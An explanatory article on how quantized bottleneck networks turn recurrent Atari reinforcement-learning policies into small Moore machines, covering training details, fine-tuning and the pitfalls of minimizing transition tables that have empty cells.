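# Extracting Moore machines from recurrent reinforcement learning policies with quantized bottlenecks

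## Recurrent policies, memory and finite-state machines

A recurrent policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions and carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory is a list of numbers that is hard to interpret. Quantized bottleneck insertion replaces that list, and the features the network takes from its input, with discrete codes. A researcher can then write the policy as a finite-state machine, a set of states and the transitions between them, which is sometimes small enough to draw on one page. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) introduced the method in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* and tested it on small synthetic tasks and on networks that play Atari video games. Some of the machines showed behavior that is hard to spot by watching the agent play. For instance, a few networks with good scores did not use the screen.

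### What an agent sees and what it must remember

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, here a computer program, by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a frame of a game, and picks an action, such as a joystick move. The environment occasionally returns a reward. The policy is the rule that chooses an action from the information available to the agent, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Murphy's (2024) overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, divides the agent into an internal state, which changes with every new observation, and a policy that reads only that state.

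In Atari research, an episode runs from the reset of the game to its natural end, often the loss of the last life, and the score is the sum of the rewards in the episode. Almost every experiment on extracted machines uses the score to judge whether a machine is as good as the network it came from. The score is a rough measure because, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), an agent in some games can maximize it by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would take to be the goal.

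One observation is often not enough for an agent to choose its action well. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The standard model of such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the environment has a true state that changes probabilistically depending on the agent's action. The agent never sees this state, only an observation that depends on it and may omit much of it. The best it can do is act on its whole history of observations and actions, or on a summary that keeps everything in the history relevant to the choice. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) calls this summary a sufficient statistic and describes a recurrent network's memory as a learned approximation to it.

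Recurrent memory is one of several ways to handle partial observability. Many Atari agents receive the last few frames stacked together, which makes the direction of a moving object visible. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) compares the options and explains that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, look back over a fixed window of past inputs. A recurrent network keeps no past inputs and must store whatever it needs from them in a vector of fixed size. The Atari networks that Koul and colleagues trained take one frame at a time, so any information about motion would have to come from this vector.

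### The recurrent policy as three functions

Koul and colleagues write the policy as a loop of three operations. At time t, the network has a memory vector, or hidden state, h_t and receives an observation o_t.

- It computes observation features f_t from o_t. When the observation is an image, a convolutional network does this work.
- It chooses an action a_t = π(h_t). The function π is usually a single layer that gives each available action a probability.
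- It computes the next memory h_(t+1) = δ(f_t, h_t).

In this loop, π reads only the memory, so an observation can affect the agent's behaviour only by changing the memory first. Taken literally, the indices imply that a frame first influences the action one step after it arrives. But when Koul and colleagues later record a network's transitions, they pair each action with the memory that already includes the current frame. This second reading is easier to keep in mind, and the rest of the argument does not depend on the difference.

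In the Atari networks h_t has 32 numbers, and δ is a gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU first computes a candidate memory c, a fresh proposal for all 32 numbers, from the current features and the old memory. It also computes a gate z, which is 32 numbers between 0 and 1. The new memory is then a blend, unit by unit:

h_(t+1) = (1 − z) × h_t + z × c

Where the gate is near 0, the old value stays, and where it is near 1, the candidate replaces it. A second gate controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate.

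The arithmetic is simple, but the result is very hard to interpret. Training assigns no meaning to any particular unit, so there is no reason to expect unit 7 to hold the position of the ball. Every new value can depend on all 32 old values and on all the features. The values are continuous, so the network may never visit exactly the same vector twice, and an observer has no obvious way to tell a meaningful change from a negligible one. Rounding by hand does not help much, because even with only three levels per unit, 32 units allow about 1.9 quadrillion combinations.

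Heat maps that highlight the influential pixels in a frame are a common alternative to extracting a finite-state machine. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) object in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that these maps give no insight into how a recurrent policy uses its memory.

Koul and colleagues base their case for extraction on the hypothesis that the continuous memory in many networks tracks one or more discrete concepts, which a discrete code could reveal. They do not expect this to hold for every network. If a policy needs fine gradations of some quantity, a machine with few states will lose them, and a machine with enough states to keep them may be too large to understand.

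### Moore machines and Mealy machines

A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed output. Formally it consists of

- a finite set H of states, one of which, h_0, is the start state;
- a finite set O of input symbols;
- a finite set A of outputs, which here are actions;
- a transition function Δ: H × O → H, which gives the next state for each state and input symbol;
- an output function λ: H → A, which gives the action for each state.

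A finite-state machine with three states can control a corridor light with a motion sensor. At each tick the sensor sends "motion" or "still", and the light should stay on for one extra tick after the motion ends.

| State | Action | Next state on "motion" | Next state on "still" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (start) | light off | Occupied | Empty |
| Occupied | light on | Occupied | Waiting |
| Waiting | light on | Occupied | Empty |

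A diagram of this machine would have three circles, each with its action written inside and two labelled arrows leaving it. If the sensor outputs motion, still, still, the machine passes through Occupied, Waiting and Empty, and the light is on, on, off. The machine's only memory is the distinction between Occupied and Waiting. They have the same action but can't be merged, because a "still" symbol keeps the light on from Occupied and turns it off from Waiting.

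A Mealy machine attaches its outputs to the arrows, so the output depends on both the current state and the current input. The corridor light then needs only two states, one for "the last symbol was motion" and one for "the last symbol was still". The light is off only when the machine is in the second state and receives "still" again. *Moore machines* (2002), following a standard textbook by Hopcroft and Ullman, defines a Moore machine's output as coming after the transition, so it depends only on the state just reached. Under that convention, the two types can perform the same translations from input to output, and converting one into the other is routine, though the Moore version may need more states.

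The recurrent policy above is already structured like a Moore machine, with its memory as the state, δ as the transition function and π as the output function. But its memory vectors and observation features do not come from finite sets, so the method has to discretize both. Some later work uses finite-state controllers whose actions may be random and may depend on the current observation, which makes them closer to Mealy machines.

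### Reactive, open-loop and mixed policies

A reactive policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. An automatic tap, for example, runs while there is a hand under the sensor, regardless of what was there a minute ago.

An open-loop policy follows a fixed sequence of actions over time, whatever happens around it. For example, an old traffic signal on a timer keeps cars waiting at red even when the road ahead is empty. Open-loop control is a reasonable technique when the surroundings are predictable. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops learning algorithms for it, on the grounds that finding one action per time step is much simpler than finding one for every possible state.

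Mixed policies use both memory and observations. The corridor light is one example, and a more sophisticated traffic signal that Columbia University uses in teaching is another. The highway light stays green until a sensor detects a car on a farm road. It then turns yellow and then red, and the farm road gets a green light until no cars remain or a long timeout expires. The controller has to keep track of its current phase as well as read the sensor.

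Once all states that behave alike have been merged, a machine's transition table shows which of these descriptions fits. In a reactive policy's table, all the rows are identical because the next state depends only on the input symbol. In an open-loop policy's table, all the columns are identical because the next state doesn't depend on the input symbol. An open-loop machine can still count by using its states as positions in a sequence, but it has finitely many states, so the sequence must repeat if the episode lasts long enough. The corridor light's table has neither pattern, since its rows differ in the "still" column and its two columns differ from each other. A policy that always takes the same action is both reactive and open-loop.

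### Determinism in Atari games

An open-loop policy can work in Atari games, though it would do poorly against a human opponent. The original console had no source of randomness, and Machado and colleagues note that in almost all the games the emulator, the software that imitates the console, starts from the same state each time. In these games, a given sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome, so an agent that always takes its most probable action will play the identical game, frame for frame, at every attempt.

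Machado and colleagues tested how far memorization can go with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the histories it has visited in a tree and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, while DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, averaged 673. The Brute also outscored DQN in Asterix, 6,909 to 3,501, but barely scored in Freeway. They then added "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25 at each step. The Brute's average fell to 148 in Space Invaders and 308 in Asterix. DQN's average barely changed in Space Invaders (687) and fell by about a tenth in Asterix (3,123).

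Sticky actions have since become a common default, though not a universal one. The *Environments* page of the Farama Foundation's current documentation for the games lists a repeat probability of 25% for the newest versions and zero for the older "v4" ones. Koul and colleagues used deterministic games in which each chosen action lasts four frames, and Danesh and colleagues also used deterministic games.

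If a network always picks its top choice in a deterministic game, replaying a recording of its actions without looking at the screen gives the same score. Every such network therefore has an open-loop equivalent, even one that computes each move carefully from the frame. This limits what can be concluded from an extracted machine. An open-loop machine that matches the network's score shows that the game can be played that well without observations, but determining whether the network itself ignores them requires examining its memory and features.

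### Automata from networks before 2018

Researchers began extracting finite automata from recurrent networks in the early 1990s. They trained small networks to recognize formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, then clustered the hidden vectors and used the clusters as the automaton's states. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, trace this technique to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992. They also cite a 1996 proof by Casey that a network which robustly learns a regular language, the kind a finite automaton can recognize, must organize its memory to correspond with that automaton. Koul and colleagues applied the idea to learned control policies, which may choose among several actions rather than accept or reject a string, and may take images as input rather than letters from a known alphabet.

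Koul and colleagues also put the discrete states inside the network, which can then continue to run and train, whereas a clustered automaton is a separate approximation of the network. They consider this an advantage over a proxy. However, Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies the method as a surrogate model, meaning an understandable policy that imitates an opaque one. Both descriptions have some merit, since the network with codes inside it keeps most of the original's components but is no longer quite the same network. How much its behaviour differs from the original's depends on how well the codes preserve the memory and the features.

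## How a quantized bottleneck is trained and inserted

The method starts from a recurrent policy that already performs well. Koul and colleagues train two small extra networks to turn the policy's vectors into discrete codes, and then splice them into the policy. Each extra network is a quantized bottleneck network (QBN). One handles the observation features f_t and the other handles the memory h_t. The procedure has five steps:

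1. Train the recurrent policy.
2. Run it and record its features and hidden states.
3. Train one QBN on the recorded features and one on the recorded hidden states, each to reproduce its own input.
4. Insert both QBNs into the policy.
5. If the score falls, fine-tune the combined network.

### Recording the policy's vectors

Koul and colleagues trained the Atari policies by ordinary reinforcement learning, using A3C, in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and update one shared set of weights. They converted each frame to grey, halved its resolution and cropped it to 80 × 80 pixels. Four convolutional layers reduce the frame to four 5 × 5 maps, and the resulting 100 features go into the GRU, which has 32 memory units. For the synthetic tasks, they already knew the best policy, so they trained the networks to imitate it.

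Koul and colleagues then ran each finished policy and stored f_t and h_t at every step. This produces two sets of vectors, F and H, which can be made as large as needed. On Atari, though, ordinary recordings would have little variety, because a policy that always takes its top action in a deterministic game repeats the same episode. The researchers therefore had the policy play normally for a random number of steps in each episode, then take a random action 30% of the time and its preferred action otherwise (epsilon-greedy with epsilon = 0.3). These recordings include situations that arise after mistakes, and Koul and colleagues found that the QBNs learned more robustly from them.

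The noise doesn't help much with situations that come up only after long stretches of good play. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. Koul and colleagues found that the network with QBNs inserted did not press it and ran out of time, because they reconstructed this rare part of the game badly.

### An autoencoder with three-valued units

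A QBN is an autoencoder, a network that learns to output a copy of its input after passing it through a middle layer. Koul and colleagues write it as

b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

The encoder E maps a recorded vector x to B numbers between −1 and 1, where B is the bottleneck size. The quantize function rounds each number to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1, and the decoder D computes b(x), an approximation of x, from the rounded values. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the distance between b(x) and x.

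Suppose that B is 4 and that the encoder outputs 0.93, −0.12, 0.33 and −0.71 for some memory vector. Rounding gives the code (1, 0, 0, −1). Any other memory vector whose outputs round to the same values gets the same code, so the decoder returns the same reconstruction for both. The difference between the two vectors is lost, but it is small if the QBN has learned well.

Koul and colleagues chose three levels so that a unit could have a negative, zero or positive influence, which they thought might be easier to interpret. They left other choices to future work. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) later reused the design to find controllers for partially observable problems, and also described a two-level version that keeps only the sign of each unit.

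The word "bottleneck" is a little misleading for the Atari networks, because the QBN's middle layer is never narrower than its input. The memory QBN takes 32 numbers as input and has 64 or 128 bottleneck units, while the features QBN takes 100 features and has 100 or 400. The QBN instead limits the precision of each unit. For example, 64 three-valued units can hold about 101 bits, while 32 numbers at standard 32-bit precision take up 1,024 bits. The memory QBN's encoder has three layers with 8B, 4B and B units, where B is the number of bottleneck units, and the decoder mirrors it. The features QBN is shallower, with one layer of 4B units before the bottleneck.

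Koul and colleagues trained each QBN until the reconstruction error stopped improving. Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks (MMN)*, a copy of the instructions for their published code, describes a further check. After each pass through the data, the code inserts the QBN into the policy, plays the game and keeps the version that scores best. This is sensible because reconstruction error weights all differences equally, so a QBN could reproduce nearly all of a vector and still lose a small detail that decides an action. The game score would reveal that loss even if the average error were low.

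### Making zero a stable value

The encoder's last layer needs an activation function, a curve that squeezes any number x into the range from −1 to 1. The usual choice is tanh. Its slope at zero is 1, the steepest point on the curve, so a small change in x moves the output away from 0 at full speed. Units rarely settle on the middle value. Koul and colleagues used a flatter curve instead:

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

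The slope of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), so the slope of φ is

φ′(x) = 1.5 (1 − tanh²(x)) − 1.5 (1 − tanh²(3x))

At x = 0 both brackets equal 1, so the slope is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Near zero, φ(x) is roughly 4x³, which is almost flat. It approaches 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for large positive x and −1 for large negative x. The curve therefore looks like a smooth staircase with a step at each of the three permitted values, −1, 0 and 1.

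| x | tanh(x) | Slope of tanh | φ(x) | Slope of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

At x = 0.6, tanh gives 0.54, which rounds to 1, while φ gives 0.33, which rounds to 0. A tanh unit rounds to 0 when x is between about −0.55 and 0.55, and a φ unit does so between about −0.79 and 0.79. The wider band helps, but φ's flat slope near x = 0 matters more because of how the QBN learns.

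### The straight-through gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how the error would change if the weight changed slightly, by multiplying together the slopes of all the operations between the weight and the error. It then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Rounding breaks this calculation because the slope of the quantize function is 0 everywhere except at −0.5 and 0.5, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. The encoder would therefore get a gradient of 0 and never learn. Koul and colleagues use a standard remedy, the straight-through estimator. The network still rounds when it computes its output, but the algorithm treats the slope of the rounding step as 1 when it computes gradients. The gradient that reaches the encoder is then the slope of the error at the rounded value, multiplied by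 φ′(x).

The straight-through estimate is not the true gradient, and it can push a unit in the wrong direction. Suppose the decoder would do best if a unit had the value 0.3, and the error is the squared distance from 0.3. The unit can only output −1, 0 or 1, so 0 is the best available value, with an error of 0.09. But the slope of the error at 0 is −0.6, so the straight-through rule keeps pushing the unquantized value x up. Once x crosses the threshold, the output jumps to 1 and the error rises to 0.49. The slope there is +1.4, which pushes x back down, and the unit can go on flipping between 0 and 1.

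φ greatly reduces the push on a unit near 0. At x = 0.1, the push is 0.6 × 0.11, or about 0.07, compared with 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59, for a tanh unit. It therefore takes many errors in the same direction to move a φ unit away from 0.

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, investigated why following a false gradient works. They studied a two-layer network with on/off units and normally distributed inputs, and compared several replacements for the missing slope. With the slope of a clipped ramp, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side, they proved that each step reduces the expected error if the steps are small enough. With a constant slope of 1, the proof fails near certain minima because the false gradient doesn't vanish there. They saw the same problem in image classifiers with units limited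 to a few levels, where training with the constant slope could leave a good solution and end up at a clearly worse one.

The QBN is closer to the good case in the proofs than the phrase "slope of 1" suggests. Rounding comes right after φ, so the stand-in slope for the two steps together is the slope of φ, and φ is flat at all three permitted values. This is an analogy, because the proofs don't cover autoencoders with three-valued units. Koul and colleagues report only that the simple estimator was quite effective for training QBNs.

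Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) list the bias as a limitation of the design in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also object that rounding cannot represent random memory updates, because the same memory code and observation always lead to the same next code.

### How many codes there are, and how many occur

Each unit independently takes one of three values, so B units allow 3^B codes. Four units allow 81 codes, and the 64 units for the Atari memory allow about 3.4 × 10^30.

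Koul and colleagues point out that the policy reaches very few of the possible codes. A run of 1,000 steps can produce at most 1,000 different codes. In Pong, the 64-unit network used 380 memory codes, and the highest count among the six Atari networks was 2,621, in Boxing.

A researcher can't choose in advance how many codes will occur. A smaller B lowers the maximum, but the actual number depends on how the encoder spreads the hidden vectors. A tiny difference between two of these vectors can flip one unit out of 64 and create a new code that has no meaning of its own. Hudák and colleagues call the growth in possible codes an exponential blow-up. Their own networks choose among a preset number of memory states, using a technique called Gumbel softmax.

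### Inserting the bottlenecks

Koul and colleagues describe a trained QBN as a wire with some noise on it, since it passes on its input with small errors. They cut the policy in two places and put a wire in each. After insertion, one step of the network runs as follows:

- The convolutional layers compute the features f_t from the frame, as before.
- The features QBN replaces f_t with its reconstruction, b_f(f_t).
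- The GRU combines this reconstruction with the stored memory and computes a new memory vector.
- The memory QBN replaces the new vector with its reconstruction. The action layer reads the reconstruction, and the GRU receives it as stored memory at the next step.

Each reconstruction depends only on its code, so no other information can pass from one step to the next. The next memory code is a fixed function of the current memory code and the current features code, and the action probabilities are a fixed function of the memory code. Together with a start state, these two functions define a Moore machine whose output is the most probable action. Koul and colleagues call the result a Moore machine network. Neural networks still compute the two functions, but their inputs and outputs now come from finite sets.

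The features QBN is unnecessary if the inputs are already discrete, so Koul and colleagues left it out when they tested the method on strings of 0s and 1s. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) also uses a single QBN, placed just before the layer that produces the action probabilities.

Errors in the QBNs' reconstructions can change the policy's behaviour. Errors in the memory are harder to contain than errors in the observations, because the GRU uses the distorted memory to compute the next one. Errors from the two QBNs can also add up. Koul and colleagues inserted two small QBNs, with four units each, into a network trained on Tracker, a synthetic task that requires both memory and observations. The network performed perfectly with either QBN alone but scored 98% with both, and fine-tuning did not raise that score.

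### Fine-tuning on action probabilities

Koul and colleagues found that the network often performed nearly as well as the original immediately after the bottlenecks were inserted. When it did not, they trained it further on the recordings of the original policy's play, to match the probability the original gives each action. They did not use the game's rewards in this training because they wanted to represent the original policy, not find a better one.

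They also tried training the network just to choose the same action as the original, and found this much less stable. They do not explain why, but a small example suggests a reason. Suppose that in some situation the original policy gives "up" a probability of 0.48, "stay" 0.47 and "down" 0.05. A standard loss for this kind of training is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the target probability of action a and q(a) is the network's. The network computes q from one raw score per action, and the slope of L with respect to each score is simply q(a) − p(a). If the network already matches the original's probabilities, all three slopes are 0 and training leaves it alone. If the target is the single action "up", p becomes (1, 0, 0) and the slopes are −0.52, 0.47 and 0.05. Training then pushes the network towards certainty in a situation where the original was almost indifferent.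 In a neighbouring situation where "stay" is ahead by 0.01, the push goes the other way.

The probabilities also contain more information about the original policy than a list of chosen actions does, because they distinguish close choices from obvious ones.

### Training discrete memory from scratch

Koul and colleagues train a continuous network first, then compress its vectors and repair the result. They found it difficult to train a network with the rounding built in from the start on anything beyond simple problems, even where an ordinary recurrent network learned fairly easily, and they never got a high-scoring network this way on Atari. Zeng and colleagues had done something similar in 1993 with networks that recognized formal languages.

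The paper doesn't diagnose the failure. The straight-through estimator probably contributed. When an action depends on something that happened 50 steps earlier, the gradient passes back through 50 rounding steps, and each one adds error. Reinforcement learning gradients are already noisy, and the codes would keep changing while the action layer was learning to use them.

Inserting QBNs afterwards avoids most of this. The continuous network has already learned what to remember, and each recorded vector is a separate training example with a fixed target. Koul and colleagues say QBNs trained extremely fast on the synthetic tasks because they didn't need to learn how events at different times relate.

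Direct training can work when the training signal is better. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a policy whose only memory is a discrete code, trained from the start with straight-through gradients. The policy learns by imitating an expert, so it gets a correct action at every step instead of waiting for a reward. Training also penalizes codes that are hard to predict from the current observation, which discourages the policy from storing what it can already see. The action layer reads both the observation and the code, so the code needs to store less information than in a Moore machine. These results don't show that the same approach would succeed on Atari from rewards alone.

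### The objection that the machine is not the agent

The method is meant to explain an existing agent by altering it. Milani, Topin and colleagues make this their main criticism in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which is separate from Saulières's survey. They argue that researchers change the agent while producing a small machine and then treat the two as equivalent. The agent acts as if it were following the machine, but "it is not internally behaving this way".

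Koul and colleagues can argue that the codes lie on the network's only path from past observations to present actions. In the Moore machine network, the codes are the mechanism, because changing a code changes the decoded memory and therefore what the network does next.

It is less clear whether this also holds for the original policy, and that depends on how much fine-tuning the network needed. If the score stays the same after insertion without any fine-tuning, then the original GRU and action layer play just as well on reconstructed vectors. This is fairly strong evidence that the details lost in rounding did not matter to the original policy, at least in the situations it normally encounters.

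Fine-tuning weakens this argument because it trains the assembled network, so the GRU and the action layer may change along with the QBNs and come to rely on distinctions that the original did not use. Matching the action probabilities keeps the outputs close but does not directly constrain how the network computes them. In Pong, fine-tuning recovered a single point, while in Breakout it raised a score below 90 to around 400, so the Pong machine is much better evidence about the original network than the Breakout machine is.

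Minimization, the merging of states that behave alike, is a further departure, and the one Milani and colleagues single out. The reply doesn't address it. The Pong network mentioned above uses 380 memory codes, and the machine that Koul and colleagues obtained from it has four states. Each state groups codes whose recorded behaviour matches, but the network still has separate codes.

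## From discrete codes to a small machine

A Moore machine network is not directly readable because neural networks still compute its transitions. Koul and colleagues therefore extract the transitions into a table, then minimize the table by merging rows and columns. Minimization accounts for most of the reduction in size, but it involves choices that the recorded play does not determine, and these can change the structure of the final machine.

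### Recording the transitions

Koul and colleagues run the Moore machine network in its environment and record four things at each step: the previous memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action that follows. They then replace each distinct code with a single symbol, so a string of 64 values might become "state 17". If the record contains p different memory codes and q different observation codes, the transition table has p rows and q columns. Each cell holds the next state, and a separate list gives the action for each state.

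A run fills only the table cells it passes through. The Pong network with 380 memory codes also had 374 observation codes, so its table had 142,120 cells. A run of 2,000 steps could fill at most 2,000 of them, or about 1.4%. The largest Boxing table had more than 6.8 million cells. An empty cell means only that the network never received that observation in that state during the recording.

Koul and colleagues describe a table of the transitions seen in the data. In principle the network could fill the remaining cells, since the decoders can turn any pair of codes back into vectors and the GRU can compute a next memory from them. But many pairs never arise in play, such as the memory from the end of a game with the frame from its beginning, and the GRU's output for such a pair may be meaningless. The next memory may also have a code that is not in the table yet, which would add another row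 of empty cells.

### Merging states in a full table

Minimization is simple when every cell of the transition table has an entry. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from either of them. To find equivalent states, the algorithm first groups states by action. It then splits a group whenever an input sends two of its members to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. Each remaining group becomes one state of the smallest machine.

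IIT Kharagpur's lecture notes *FSM minimisation* include a short proof that only one such grouping exists. Minimizing a full table therefore always gives the same machine, regardless of the order of the steps. This is not guaranteed if some cells are empty.

### Merging states with empty cells

Koul and colleagues use a method that M. C. Paull and S. H. Unger published in 1959 for simplifying "incompletely specified" machines, whose tables have missing entries. Circuit designers were its first users. *A Computer Program for Simplifying Incompletely Specified Sequential Machines* (Ebersole and Lecoq, 1968) describes a version that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to design support equipment for the Mariner spacecraft's central computer.

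The method replaces equivalence with a weaker relation called compatibility. Two states are compatible if nothing in the table tells them apart. For a Moore machine, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Cross out every pair of states with different actions. For each remaining pair, look at the columns where both rows have an entry and note the two next states. If those two form a crossed-out pair, cross out the first pair as well. Repeat until nothing changes. The surviving pairs are compatible.
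2. Collect the states into the largest possible groups in which every pair is compatible.
3. Choose some of these groups, or parts of them, so that every state is in at least one. Then check that the choice is closed, meaning that for each group and each observation, the next states of all the members lie together in one chosen group. Each chosen group becomes a state of the small machine.

Step 3 can take several attempts. In one of Ebersole and Lecoq's examples, the groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} cover all the states of a six-state machine. But one input sends states in the first group to states 3 and 6, which are not together in either group, so the choice fails. Splitting the larger group gives {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, which works. Ebersole and Lecoq point out that other three-state machines would also work. The user of their program chose the groups and typed them in, and the program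 checked them.

The procedure treats empty cells as wildcards. If state 3 goes to state 6 on some input and state 4 has an empty cell for that input, the two do not conflict there, and the merged state goes to state 6.

The wildcards also mean that compatibility isn't transitive. Suppose that states X, Y and Z all have the action "up". On some observation, X goes to a state with the action "up" and Z goes to one with the action "down", while Y has an empty cell. Y is compatible with both X and Z, but X and Z are not compatible with each other. Merging Y with X makes the small machine respond to that observation in Y with "up", and merging Y with Z makes it respond with "down", though the table contains no evidence for either response.

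The lecture notes from IIT Kharagpur work through a six-state example with six closed groupings, which give machines of three to six states. In the smallest, one original state belongs to two groups. Finding the smallest machine is a hard search problem in general. Saarland University's program *MeMin* translates it into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

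In Ebersole and Lecoq's first example, a circuit designer can fill the blanks with any entry because they stand for transitions that cannot occur. A blank in a policy's table only means that the transition did not occur during recording. The agent may meet that transition in the next game, where the choice of entry would matter.

### Merging observation symbols

A circuit's inputs are fixed, so the standard method does not merge input columns. Koul and colleagues add a step that merges observation symbols with identical effects. If o1 and o2 lead to the same next state from every state, one symbol can replace both. Their poster on the method shows this step separately from the merging of states.

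Koul and colleagues state that this step preserves equivalence to the original machine, which is clearly right for a full table. If the table has gaps, "identical" could mean that two columns agree wherever both have an entry, or that they must also be empty in the same places. The first reading merges far more columns and involves the same kind of guess as merging states.

### One record, two machines

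An invented six-step run shows how much can depend on these guesses. The network's memory starts in state A and returns to it on the last step. Each observation occurs once, and the actions alternate between "up" and "down".

| Step | State before | Observation | State after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | o1 | B | up |
| 2 | B | o2 | C | down |
| 3 | C | o3 | D | up |
| 4 | D | o4 | E | down |
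| 5 | E | o5 | F | up |
| 6 | F | o6 | A | down |

The transition table has 36 cells, of which six have an entry. Each row has one entry and each column has one entry.

Suppose first that someone merges the states before the observations. B, D and F share the action "up", and no two of their rows have an entry in the same column, so nothing tells them apart. The same goes for A, C and E, which share the action "down". The result has two states:

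| State | Action | Next state on o1, o3, o5 | Next state on o2, o4, o6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up (B, D, F) | up | empty | Down |
| Down (A, C, E) | down | Up | empty |

Each observation leads to only one state, so the table can be read as a rule to go up after o1, o3 or o5 and down after o2, o4 or o6. Filling the two gaps to match this rule makes the rows identical, as they would be for a reactive policy, so the machine seems to need no memory.

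Now suppose we merge the observations first. No two columns have an entry in the same row, so they don't conflict, and all six can merge into one symbol. The result is a ring of six states, A to B to C and so on, that advances by one state at every step regardless of the input. This is an open-loop policy that seems to ignore its observations and count steps. Merging the states afterwards reduces the machine to two alternating states, but it stays open-loop.

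Both machines reproduce the six recorded steps perfectly and differ only on observation sequences outside the record. If a new run starts with o2, the reactive machine goes down and the open-loop machine goes up. The original network would do one or the other, but the record does not show which.

The minimized machine looks reactive whenever no observation symbol appears in more than one row of the transition table. States with the same action then never conflict, so merging the states first leaves one state for each action used, and each observation always leads to the same state. A truly reactive network can produce the same kind of machine, so Koul and colleagues' smallest Pong machines, which have three states for three actions, fit both explanations.

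### How the published program treats empty cells

Koul and colleagues do not explain what their program does with an empty cell, either in the paper or in the instructions for their code. The copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms describes only a final step that lists the quantized states and observations to form a machine, minimizes it, and saves the original and minimized machines as text files. The published results still allow a fairly firm inference about how the program handles empty cells.

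Danesh and colleagues extracted a Pong machine with 383 states and 369 observation symbols. None of the states was a decision point, meaning a state where the next state depends on the observation. Minimizing the machine with the same Paull and Unger method reduced it to three states, all of them decision points.

To produce decision points, the program must have merged rows with entries in different columns, treating their empty cells as wildcards. A strict rule would not have allowed this. In *Theory Minimisation*, part of the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked proofs, two states match only if each combination of input and output is possible from both or from neither. Under that rule, only states with entries in the same columns can merge. Every state in the Pong table had a single destination, so a merged state would also have had a single destination, and there would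 still have been no decision points.

The rule for merging observations looks stricter. In Koul and colleagues' smallest Pong machine, each observation determines the next state, regardless of the current one. With three states, a full transition table would therefore have at most three different columns, one for each destination. The machine still has 10 observation symbols, most likely because their columns differ in which cells are empty.

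The order matters here, as in the six-step example. Every state in Danesh and colleagues' Pong table had only one destination, so no two columns could conflict. A program that merged observations first, with wildcards, would have reduced all 369 symbols to one and produced an open-loop machine.

### What "equivalent" means

Koul and colleagues call the minimized machine equivalent to the extracted one. When the transition table has empty cells, this is guaranteed only for the recorded transitions. The guarantee follows from the closure check. If the small machine starts in a group that contains the network's first code, closure ensures that each recorded transition the network makes moves the small machine to a group containing the new code. All the codes in a group have the same action, so the two machines act alike at every step as long as the network makes only recorded transitions.

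This limits what we can learn from the scores of minimized machines. Koul and colleagues tested 24 combinations of Atari network and bottleneck size, and the score was the same before and after minimization in every case. But a deterministic game replayed by the same policy goes through the same transitions. If the record covers the whole game, the small machine has to get the same score, whatever it does in the cells that used to be empty. The matching scores confirm that the program merged states correctly, but they provide little evidence of how the machine would respond to anything new.

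Chopper Command is an exception in the results published with the code. A machine for the game had 3,710 states and scored 4,000, while its minimized version had 38 states and scored 1,890. The scores would have been equal if the test had followed only recorded transitions. Either play reached a transition missing from the record and the minimized machine handled it wrongly, or the program merged states incorrectly. Minimized machines also lose points in Lunar Lander, which has random events.

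Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, draw the distinction more clearly. To extract an automaton from a network that recognizes a formal language, they first build one that memorizes a sample of strings, then merge its states. They call this second step state merging, which preserves the network's decisions on the sample, and reserve "minimization" for an operation on a fully defined automaton that preserves decisions on all strings. By these definitions, most of what Koul and colleagues do to an Atari machine is state merging.

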